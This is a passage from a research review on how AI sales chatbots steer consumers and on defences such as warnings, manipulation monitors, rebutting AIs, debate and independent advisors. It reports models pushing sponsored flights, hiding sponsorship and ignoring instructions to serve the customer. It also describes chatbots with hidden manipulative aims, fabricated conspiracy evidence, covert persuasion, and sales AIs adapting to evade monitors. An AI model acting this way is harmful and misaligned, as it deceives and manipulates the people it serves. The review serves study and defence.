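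Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). The spread between models shows that how much an AI steers customers depends on which model the operator chooses, as well as on the operator's instructions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

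In another test, the simulated customer asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Most models brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials. The researchers found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops. But as with the books, the models often left out information the customer needed. When they mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to say it was sponsored 65% of the time on average.

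Wu and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to act only in the customer's interest. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many did not stop. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time. Anyone building an independent advisor should therefore test how it behaves, because a model may not act in the customer's interest even when told to.

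A customer may be able to undo this milder steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats the experiments on twelve models and adds a short request from the user, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long. The request removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models, except in a test where the sponsored product was itself harmful. To use this defense, though, the customer has to suspect a problem and know what to ask. It may also work less well on a chatbot firmly instructed to sell, like those in the book and fund experiments.

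### Advice from an AI with nothing to sell

AI advice doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who discussed it with nobody. The differences were not statistically significant.

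The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. The confidence intervals are consistent with talking to the AI lowering the average gift by as much as £10 or raising it by about £1. But participants rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, so one might have expected some visible change in what they gave.

The AI's instructions probably explain this. Maier and colleagues did not tell the AI to persuade anyone, and it mostly went along with what people already had in mind, affirming the participant's plan in 87% of conversations. Human advisors did so in 47%. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged about £37. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to raise money, and it succeeded.

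These null results are therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a sales AI would be, but they suggest a risk for independent advisors. If a sales chatbot has persuaded someone to choose an overpriced kettle, a neutral assistant this agreeable might approve the choice. An independent advisor probably needs instructions to compare the alternatives and to disagree when the evidence is against the user's choice.

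An AI can also influence people without anyone telling it to. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a health care experiment that used patients' medical records. In the control group, 88.8% of visits ended in a prescription. The share was 4.5 percentage points lower in the group that received AI advice. The models tended to be cautious about medicines and to encourage diagnostic tests. The strength of these tendencies varied widely between developers, so the models were not simply reflecting the clinical evidence.

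That effect is about the same as the median effect in trials of academic detailing, though it isn't clear that the patients were better off with fewer prescriptions. The result also shows that an advisor with no sponsor can still be biased. If a public body built an advisor on a commercial model, the advisor would inherit any bias the developer had left in the model.

### Compared with what

How harmful a sales AI is also depends on what it replaces. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot has no fixed effect, because researchers always measure its effect against some alternative. In one experiment Tappin describes, people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with a chatbot than after watching YouTube, but no less lonely than after chatting with a stranger online.

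Tappin applies the same argument to political persuasion. Recent chatbots have large effects compared with no message and smaller effects compared with written messages. The evidence is mixed on how they compare with video advertisements. Tappin points out that few people want to spend five or ten minutes discussing politics with a chatbot, so a less persuasive advertisement that many more people watch could have a greater total effect.

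Getting people's attention is less of a problem in shopping than in politics. A campaign has to find people willing to talk about immigration, but someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a book has started the conversation and wants an answer. What the chatbot replaces still matters a great deal, and the fund experiment allows several comparisons.

A chatbot that promotes the worse fund lowers a saver's chance of a good choice by about 29 percentage points compared with choosing alone. The loss is about 14 points compared with advice from a lay person on commission who promotes the same fund. Compared with a professional on commission, it is about 4 points, which could be due to chance. A biased AI therefore does the most harm to people who would otherwise have had no advisor, and it may reach many of them because it is cheap to run.

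When professionals promoted the worse fund, 38% of investors chose the better one, compared with 87% when the chatbot promoted the better fund. An honest AI could therefore do more good by replacing a biased advisor than by arguing with one, because the investor would never hear the sales pitch.

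## Experiments that set a warning or a second AI against the persuader

An honest advisor can't always replace a biased one, because a shop's own chatbot will usually talk to its customers first. Researchers have tried several ways to protect people who hear a biased pitch, from a short warning beforehand to a second AI that argues back. Most of these experiments were about political or personal beliefs rather than purchases, so they are only a rough guide to shopping.

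### Warnings before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a four-sentence warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was that language models can sound confident, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked to a model that tried to change their minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. The warning reduced the change in their answers by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

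This is an offset of about half, but that estimate could be too low. The model argued against participants' existing views unless they started near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Some of the 8.4-point average change without a warning was probably this drift, which a warning can't prevent. If drift accounted for 2 of the 8.4 points, the offset would be about 63%.

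The 48% could also be too high. It is an average of percentage reductions across topics. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead, the warning removed 2.1 points, a quarter of 8.4 points. The two averages weight the topics differently, so a quarter isn't a proper estimate either, but the narrow confidence interval understates the uncertainty about the offset.

Some participants also learned which way the model would argue, and this made no detectable difference. In another experiment, disclosing the chatbot's aim reduced persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a campaign's chatbot about one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue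 for and an order to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label and instructions. The offset was therefore about zero for the label alone and 50% for the label with the instructions.

The label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of participants in every group, with or without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. They may not have known that the AI was working for someone. This would also explain why telling people the direction of the argument added nothing in the American experiment, where they had already learned from the general warning that a model can have motives of its own. Once people know that, they can see from the conversation which way it is pushing.

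A general warning also has the practical advantage that anyone can issue one, while showing people a chatbot's instructions requires the operator to disclose them truthfully.

Both defences worked much better than similar ones in experiments on buying. Labels and a warning had an offset of only 17% in the e-book experiment, and disclosing the bank's interest did almost nothing in the fund experiment. This may be because someone who distrusts a chatbot on housing policy can keep the opinion they already had, while someone choosing among thousands of unfamiliar novels has no prior opinion and no source other than the chatbot. If so, warnings alone will help least when people are buying something they know little about.

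### AI Watchdog

AI Watchdog, a monitor with a cartoon dog, is designed to warn people at the moment a chatbot tries to steer them. To test it, Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 Americans to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot's help. The chatbot followed a script that included manipulation in ten of its 28 messages. It might flatter the user, claim a memory only a human could have, or describe one hotel warmly and the other in a single plain sentence. After each manipulative message, participants decided whether to go along with the chatbot.

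The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30.

| Protection | Followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Just-in-time warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Just-in-time warning that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning did significantly better than no protection, but the experiment was too small to show that the other three don't work. The briefings lowered the rate by about 12 points, two thirds as much as the dismissible warning, and the results were close to significant (p = 0.073). The two kinds of just-in-time warning didn't differ significantly from each other. These results suggest that just-in-time warnings can help, and that making people write a reply had no visible benefit to justify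 the effort.

We can't calculate an offset from these figures, because no group used a chatbot that wasn't trying to steer them. Many of the suggestions were fairly harmless, and people would have accepted some of them from an honest assistant. If b is the percentage they would have accepted anyway, then

offset = 18 ÷ (71.7 − b)

The offset is 35% if b is 20, 83% if b is 50, and 154% if b is 60. The last figure would mean the warnings had put people off suggestions they would otherwise have taken. Since b can't be below zero, the offset is at least 25% if the 18-point reduction is accurate. However, the spread of the results implies a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 28 points for that reduction.

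The hotel choice is more informative, because few people would have chosen wrongly without being steered. The chatbot favoured a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price than a nearby alternative. Half of the unprotected participants chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings. Even if nobody would have chosen it without the steer, the warnings offset 74% of the steer's effect (1 − 13/50). This was one decision out of ten, and the percentages represent only about 15 people and 4, but it was also the decision most like shopping. Both hotels were real and linked to their Google listings, so a suspicious participant could check them in seconds. Warnings probably work best when checking is this easy.

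Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged one that actually was. Those who got dismissible warnings flagged hardly any more than those without protection, perhaps because they saw no need to flag a message that already had a warning. They also didn't report more manipulation afterwards. People can apparently become more careful without concluding that a chatbot is manipulating them, so researchers who only ask whether people noticed manipulation could miss a defence that works.

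### DISARM

A more detailed monitor produced a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Someone who asked about managing money, for example, might get a chatbot that pushed them towards risky decisions. About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags on every reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might work on them and the hidden aim behind it.

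Participants' belief in the statement the chatbot promoted rose by 15.3 points without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, so DISARM offset 78% of the rise. Given the uncertainty about the difference, the offset could be anywhere from about half to complete. Belief would probably have risen somewhat even without persuasion, because participants chose from topics on which they had given low ratings. If so, DISARM offset more than 78% of the rise that persuasion caused.

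However, DISARM had information that no independent monitor would have. The chatbot chose its tactic and aim before each reply, and DISARM displayed both. Smith and colleagues designed it this way to test the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of detection.

They also had a language model try to infer the tactics and aims from the text alone, but it failed, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 against two human readers on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human readers scored only 0.35 to 0.49 against each other. The 78% offset therefore shows what accurate disclosure can achieve, but nobody has yet built a monitor that can provide it.

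Working from the text alone, AI Watchdog matched the script about 80% of the time. But its task was easier because the script called for obvious manipulation. The chatbot had to give one hotel several warm sentences and the other exactly one plain sentence. Smith and colleagues made their chatbot subtler after people in an early test recognised its manipulation without help.

A monitor for shopping could avoid part of this problem because it may not need to infer the chatbot's aim. Customers can guess that a shop's chatbot is meant to sell, and Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as their specific one. Tactics would be harder to detect, because the chatbots in the e-book experiment sold mostly by neglecting the other books, leaving no suspicious phrase to highlight. A monitor with access to the catalogue could point out a good book that the chatbot had passed over, but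 it would then be giving advice as well as warnings.

Participants' behaviour also suggests that they needed arguments to use against the chatbot. About 40% of the messages written by DISARM users showed no resistance. When users resisted, they disputed the chatbot's claims roughly six times as often as they questioned its motives.

### Rebuttal after the pitch

The largest offsets come from a project in which one AI misled people and another corrected it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence.

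When the AI argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points. A second conversation, in which another AI rebutted the false claims, then lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The second conversation therefore offset about 143% of the first one's effect (1 − (−5.8 ÷ 13.6)). In another experiment with the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell to 3.2 points below its starting level, an offset of 127%. Lowering belief below its starting level was desirable here because a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

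The second AI had two large advantages, though. It received the full transcript of the first conversation and the first AI's instructions. Before it began, participants also read a notice that the first AI might have used false or fabricated information, and they had to confirm that they understood. The researchers included the notice and the rebuttal to avoid leaving people with false beliefs, so they had no need to separate the effects of the two and didn't measure belief in between.

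The participants whose AI argued against the theory received no such admission before giving their new rating, and their belief fell by 12.1 points. This gives a rough idea of the effect of rebuttal alone. If a rebuttal had the same effect on people who had just heard the case for the theory, it would offset 89% of their 13.6-point increase in belief (12.1 ÷ 13.6). The remaining 7 points or so of that group's fall would come from the admission and from the second AI's knowledge of what to rebut. This is only a guess. The rebuttal might have a larger effect on people who have just become more convinced, because their belief has further to fall, or a smaller one, because they have just read several hundred words of argument for the theory.

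A second AI would have less to use against a sales chatbot. About a quarter of the claims that GPT-4o without safeguards made in support of the theories were false, whereas the book chatbots rarely invented anything. Learning which books the chatbots had promoted also changed few people's minds.

One result from the fourth experiment suggests that the rebuttal did more than make people distrust what they had heard before. Participants whose AI had argued against the theory also had the corrective conversation, and the earlier drop in their belief persisted. If the second AI had only discredited the first, their belief should have risen again.

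Corrections also seem to work better as conversations. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues recruited 472 people who held conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 who held them about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both experiments ran in the days after the event. Talking to an AI that argued against the theory reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more, respectively, than reading a list of the known facts. The list reduced belief by only about a point more than a chat about something unrelated.

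No AI had promoted these theories, so there is no offset to calculate. But the results are much like those of the first trial of academic detailing, where visits changed prescribing and mailed leaflets did not. The conversation may have worked better because it answered each person's own reasons, or because it gave them more to read. Either way, a public body trying to counter sales chatbots should probably not rely on publishing comparison charts.

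### Two AIs in front of the same person

In debate experiments, people hear two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before they decide. Researchers run them mainly to learn how humans could supervise AIs more capable than themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each AI had three turns of up to 100 words.

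The share of people who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. Another group questioned a single AI that argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

Debate raised accuracy from 41% to about 58%, but only the rise above 50% suggests that the true side was more convincing. People would be right half the time by guessing, so a debate that only made them doubt their mistaken views could raise accuracy to 50%.

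*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives stronger support, because its participants' accuracy started well above 50%. Their accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from one AI. Among people who began with mainstream scientific views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while the single AI lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%.

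This is encouraging for counter-advisors, since adding a second, opposing AI made an unhelpful conversation useful. But the single-AI results combine cases where the AI argued for the truth with cases where it argued for a falsehood. To calculate how much a second AI offsets misleading persuasion, we would need separate results for the people the single AI tried to mislead.

The debates were also more evenly matched than a contest with a shop's chatbot would be. Carro and colleagues used the same model on both sides and gave each side equal space. A shop's chatbot may have more information about the stock and the customer than an independent advisor has, and it can keep talking for as long as the customer stays.

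The shop's chatbot may also get the last word. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), AIs debated moral and other subjective questions before an AI judge. When they took turns, the judge favoured the one that spoke second. Human judges may not share this bias, but if they do, it would have helped the AI that rebutted the conspiracy theories, because that AI always spoke last. A second-opinion service would lose that advantage whenever a customer goes back to the shop's chatbot to buy.

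The independent AI also has to hold its position. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan, in which a second AI joined the conversation and argued against the persuader. It found that people follow when the persuader wins over the second AI. An overly agreeable counter-advisor could be worse than none, because its agreement would look like independent confirmation of the sales pitch.

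No published trial appears to have given people both an AI seller and an independent AI advisor for the same real purchase. Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment came closest, but neither of its advisors was selling anything.

Such a trial would not be hard to run. Researchers could repeat the e-book experiment with a neutral chatbot, a persuasive one, and a persuasive one followed by an independent AI that knows the same catalogue. They would need a little over 500 people per group to have a good chance of detecting whether the independent AI offsets a quarter of the persuasive chatbot's effect. Some of the experiments described here had groups of about that size.

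### What the offsets have in common

| Defence | Shift without it | Shift with it | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | About 0 |
| General warning (Orchinik and Rand) | 8.4 points | About 4.4 points | 48% |
| Chatbot's instructions shown beforehand (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |
| Tactics and aims shown live (Smith and colleagues) | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | 78% |
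| Notice and rebuttal afterwards (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues) | 13.6 points | −5.8 points | 143% |

Defences offset more of the persuasion the more they resemble a counter-advisor. But the most effective ones also had inside information about the persuader. DISARM had access to the chatbot's plan, and the rebutting AI was given the persuader's instructions. Of the defences in the table that worked, an outsider could offer only the general warning today.

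None of the experiments included a group that nobody tried to persuade, so all of these figures also assume that people's views would have stayed the same without the persuader. That assumption is reasonable for conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who discussed something unrelated with an AI barely changed their beliefs.

In these experiments, everyone met both the persuader and the defence, which rarely happens in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuason has little effect on political views* (2026) shows how much difference this can make. Its researchers recruited 3,160 people to use their chatbot platform, where a chatbot covertly promoted a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation at the end, in a standard survey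 experiment, shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert effect was smaller mainly because conversations in which the chatbot could persuade rarely arose naturally.

Shoppers come to a sales chatbot of their own accord, but a counter-advisor helps only those who choose to use it. If DISARM worked as well in practice as in the experiment but only one user in ten turned it on, it would offset about 8% of the persuasion across all users.

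None of the defences in the table was tested for how long its protection lasts, and repeated warnings may lose their effect as people get used to them. The only long follow-ups come from the experiments on Trump and Kirk, and their results differ. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the AI were less likely to believe that the truth about a second assassination attempt was being hidden. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no significant effect on beliefs about another attack. How long protection lasts matters less for advice given just before a purchase.

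The persuaders also did not try to get around the defences. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had no information about what users had seen, and the chatbot in the DISARM experiment had instructions to back off when someone resisted. A company that knew its customers were using a monitor would adjust its sales AI, perhaps to exaggerate more, as in the theoretical models, or to use tactics the monitor tends to miss.

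Finally, most of the researchers measured what people believed rather than what they did. AI Watchdog's users made choices about a trip to Paris, but the trip was hypothetical. Orchinik and Rand included a decision about where to donate $100, but it was one of five items in a combined score. DISARM users' opinion of the chatbot fell more than their intention to act on its advice. A counter-advisor may therefore affect what people think of a product more than whether they buy it.

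### False alarms and general distrust

A defence can also do harm by making people reject good advice. AI Watchdog's dismissible version wrongly flagged about 23% of the messages that were supposed to be harmless, or about four of 18 per person. Some of these supposedly harmless messages may have contained unscripted manipulation, but human readers found it in only about 2% of them.

At that rate, if its errors are independent, a monitor would raise at least one false alarm in more than 90% of conversations in which an honest assistant sends ten messages. Users would then see warnings about nearly every chatbot, honest or not. DISARM avoided this problem only because it copied its tags from the chatbot's plan.

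Frequent warnings may do harm by making people less likely to follow good advice. Suppose a general warning halved both effects in the fund experiment, where chatbots moved people 23.6 percentage points towards the better fund or 29.3 points away from it. People whose chatbot promoted the worse fund would then do 14.7 points better, and people whose chatbot promoted the better fund would do 11.8 points worse. The warning would help on balance only if more than about 45% of chatbots promoted the worse fund.

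The evidence on distrust is mixed. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI after the warning, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. Smith and colleagues found that trust in AI fell whether or not people had used DISARM, but they measured trust after telling everyone about the manipulation, so the result is weak evidence about the interface's effect. Belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind did fall further among people who had used DISARM.

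A better measure than general trust is whether people who have seen a warning still follow an AI that is right. None of these three teams tested this, because none included a group with an honest chatbot. It matters especially for an independent AI advisor, since a warning that AIs may have hidden motives also applies to the advisor. A public body that issued such warnings to protect people from sales chatbots could make its own advisor less effective.

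## Commercial AI advisors in use, and who seeks independent advice

The chatbots in these experiments steered people because researchers instructed them to. There is less research on commercial AI in everyday use, and the clearest cases so far involve ads next to an AI's answers rather than sales talk in the answers themselves.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes labelled ads at the bottom of an answer, visibly separate from it. Only adults on the free plan or the Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States, would see them. The company promised "answer independence", meaning ads would not influence what ChatGPT tells people.

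The ads started in the United States on 9 February. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers see total views and clicks but no conversations. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers.

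OpenAI's ad business grew quickly, reaching annualized revenue of $1 billion from tens of thousands of advertisers by the end of August, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced the ads' launch in 31 European countries that month.

OpenAI has also loosened its advertising rules. At first it kept ads out of conversations about health and politics, and its *Ad policies* limited advertisers mainly to areas such as household goods, travel and local services. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that in April the company stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal or financial advice. In August, it opened advertising to some companies in health care, finance and legal services, after a manual review of each. According to Search Engine Journal,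 the health categories include health insurance and dental services, but OpenAI still bars ads from conversations about a user's own physical or mental health.

Two outside audits support OpenAI's account of where the ads appear. In one, the marketing software company SE Ranking tried more than 50,000 commercial prompts, such as requests for product recommendations, and got an ad on about 26% of them. Search Engine Land reports that every ad appeared below the answer and that about one in seven was essentially unrelated to the prompt.

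The other audit looked at who sees the ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes how Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts to resemble users from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads, about one for every 35 conversations. These ads, too, were clearly separate from the answers, and most promoted a company rather than a particular product.

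Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods got more ads. The odds of getting an ad fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income, so a $10,000 difference lowered them by about 18% (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). The researchers couldn't say why. Advertisers may have targeted these users, or the simulated conversations may have differed in ways that attracted ads. Three of the researchers, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, discussed the analysis in October for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

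### Why a separate ad isn't a steered answer

An audit of where ads appear, such as below an answer, can't show whether anyone steered the answer, because it doesn't compare answers with and without advertising.

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users can't check whether OpenAI has adjusted answers to favour a product, because they have no access to its training data or methods. This is true of a single user, but researchers could learn a good deal without that access. OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. Researchers could set up matched free accounts, turn ads off in half of them, ask the same shopping questions on every account, and compare how often the two groups' answers recommend advertisers' products.

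This test would miss any favouritism that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone, since both sets of accounts would get it. To detect it, researchers could track how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after the company starts advertising, compared with similar companies that don't advertise.

There is a financial reason to run such tests. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who used sales data from online shops. In the United States, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought a shop $0.89 in revenue, compared with $2.45 from a Google search ad. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that a click on a ChatGPT ad is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser, but the largest account with public figures was paying $1.72.

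Advertising brings OpenAI about $1 a year per free user, and running the model for that user costs about $5. The company's projections for 2030 imply ad revenue of about $40 per free user. Ads inside the answers might well earn more, but Rijo points out that they could also make users lose trust in ChatGPT. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that unpaid visits from ChatGPT to shops fell by 6% to 8% when ads arrived, even though the ads were kept separate from the answers.

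*ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that OpenAI is already testing another format, in which ads appear while the user waits for a reply. The January announcement also mentioned that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions before deciding whether to buy. This would matter much more for this report, because an ad that answers questions is a sales chatbot. Even if properly labelled, it could work like the persuasive chatbots in the e-book experiment, where labels did little to protect people.

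Some advertising already reaches the model itself. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines outside tools that return ads among the results a model reads before it answers. The user sees any label on such an ad only if the model passes it on.

### OpenEvidence

The closest parallel to drug company sales visits is OpenEvidence, an AI that answers medical questions with citations to research. It is free for health care professionals and makes its money from advertising, often by drug and medical device companies. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites an NBC News report that about 65% of American doctors used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters. That is about 90 times the number of educational visits Australia's NPS made in two decades.

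Drug companies are therefore helping to pay for an advisor that doctors consult while treating patients. This is an unusually good position for an advertiser, because an ad in a medical journal may reach a doctor weeks before the relevant decision, and a sales representative has usually left by the time the doctor sees the patient.

But as with ChatGPT, it isn't evidence that the answers favour the advertisers. Tests of the answers so far have measured accuracy. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) found two on drug information. In one, three pharmacists scored five chatbots on 30 questions that drug information specialists had already answered. OpenEvidence averaged 17.8 out of 25, the best of the five, and ChatGPT averaged 15.7, but all five scored significantly below the specialists. In the other, on doses of long-acting antipsychotic injections, OpenEvidence was right 95%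 of the time and ChatGPT 40%.

These results are reassuring about errors but provide little evidence about commercial influence. An accurate answer can still leave out a cheaper drug that would work as well, and the chatbots in the e-book experiment sold mainly by neglecting alternatives. Advertising could also change what doctors prescribe without changing the answers. The company could measure this by showing a drug's ads to a random half of its users and comparing how often the two halves prescribe it. The data exist, since drug companies have long bought prescription records for individual doctors.

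OpenEvidence might even reduce the influence of drug marketing. If its answers summarise the evidence fairly, a doctor who has just heard a sales pitch can check the claims in a minute, and far more doctors use OpenEvidence than ever saw an academic detailer. The overall effect on prescribing could be good or bad, and NBC found people in medicine who were worried about the lack of rigorous studies of how the tool affects patients.

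NBC also asked doctors how often they click through to the sources OpenEvidence cites, and most said they did so only when an answer surprised them. This is a sensible way to save time, but it protects poorly against commercial influence because a slanted answer may not be surprising. For example, a recommendation for a well-known brand that the doctor already prescribes would hardly ever prompt a check.

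### Independent and ad-free alternatives

Consumer Reports' AskCR is the clearest example of an independent AI advisor for shoppers. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Choice on the Internet* explains why the organisation began to develop AI tools. Many websites recommend products they have never tested, often by paraphrasing the seller's description. Language models learn from these pages, so even a model with no sponsor can repeat marketing. A chatbot also tends to give one answer, whereas a search engine shows a page of competing results. AskCR avoids part of the problem by drawing on Consumer Reports' own research.

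AskCR's million questions are a respectable total for a non-profit, but OpenEvidence was involved in about a million clinical encounters every 27 hours in April 2026. AskCR's users are also members of an organisation known for independent testing, so they had shown an interest in independent advice before AskCR existed. The people most exposed to sales chatbots may never have considered joining such an organisation.

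Publicly funded advice can have low take-up even when it is free and good. NPS's medicines telephone line took about 8,000 calls a year, or roughly one for every 3,000 Australians. Surely many more people than that have a question about medicines in a given year.

People can also avoid sponsored advice by choosing an assistant without ads. OpenAI's more expensive plans don't carry them, and Qiu and Mei note that Anthropic has said its assistant, Claude, will stay free of ads and of product placements that users didn't ask for. Both companies still have their own products to sell, and they can change their policies on ads. *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, by the market research company Forrester, predicts that Anthropic will eventually change its policy, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also once opposed ads. Forrester expects only 6% of ChatGPT's users to switch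 to a paid plan to avoid them.

### An offer of free, unbiased financial advice

The best field evidence on take-up comes from a German brokerage that offered advice to a random set of its customers. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues followed about 8,000 of them in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012). LeCompte's *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice* gives the exact number, 8,195, and dates the study from May 2009 to March 2010.

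The brokerage sent each customer a message through their account, then telephoned those who didn't respond. The advice was free, and no one earned a commission from it. A computer program produced the recommendations, so they were closer to AI advice than the study's age suggests. The program was designed to diversify each customer's portfolio. For example, following the advice would have reduced the average share of German stocks in customers' portfolios from 52% to 31%.

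Only about 5%, or roughly 400 people, accepted. *Good Financial Advice* (2011), the researchers' summary, reports that they were more often male, and were older, wealthier, more experienced and more financially sophisticated than those who declined. Customers whose investments had done worst, and who therefore had the most to gain, were less likely to accept.

Most of the people who accepted the offer of advice then ignored it. More than a third went against it, buying securities the program hadn't recommended and selling ones it had advised them to keep. The few who followed the advice ended up with better portfolios, though those who ignored it would have gained even more by following it.

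Effort may explain some of this, since the average customer would have had to replace 75% of their portfolio to follow the advice fully. But these customers were already replacing about 70% of their holdings every year, so they weren't reluctant to trade. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that customers may not have seen how this advice differed from everything else they read about investing, and that more trust might help. Some may also have doubted that free advice from their own broker was unbiased.

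In a survey that the researchers cite, more than 80% of German investors said they consulted a financial advisor before investing, so the low take-up doesn't mean that people dislike advice. The brokerage's customers were probably less interested in advice than most savers, because they traded actively and had chosen to invest for themselves. The 5% figure comes from one company, one kind of decision and one offer, and take-up of other services could be much higher or lower.

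Doctors have been far more willing than the brokerage's customers to accept advice. In the first trial of academic detailing, 92% of those offered visits agreed to meet the pharmacist. Personal contact can't fully explain the difference, because the brokerage also telephoned its customers. The pharmacist asked for a few minutes to discuss one decision, whereas the brokerage proposed to rebuild most of a portfolio the customer had chosen. OpenEvidence needed no visits because it answers questions doctors already have.

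This is a problem for any AI that offers only second opinions, because a shopper who has just asked a sales chatbot for advice already has an answer. People don't always use a second advisor even when one is immediately available. When participants in Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment had to type a ten-character code to see the personal AI's advice, they did so in only 30% of rounds. An independent advisor would probably reach more people if they asked it before a sales chatbot.

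Advertising and independent advice may also reach different people. In the ChatGPT audit, poorer accounts saw more ads, while in the German study, wealthier customers were more likely to accept advice. The two studies cover different countries and products, but if the pattern is general, voluntary advice will be least helpful to the people most exposed to commercial AI.

### Take-up multiplied by offset

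To estimate a counter-advisor's effect on everyone exposed to the persuader, multiply its offset among users by take-up:

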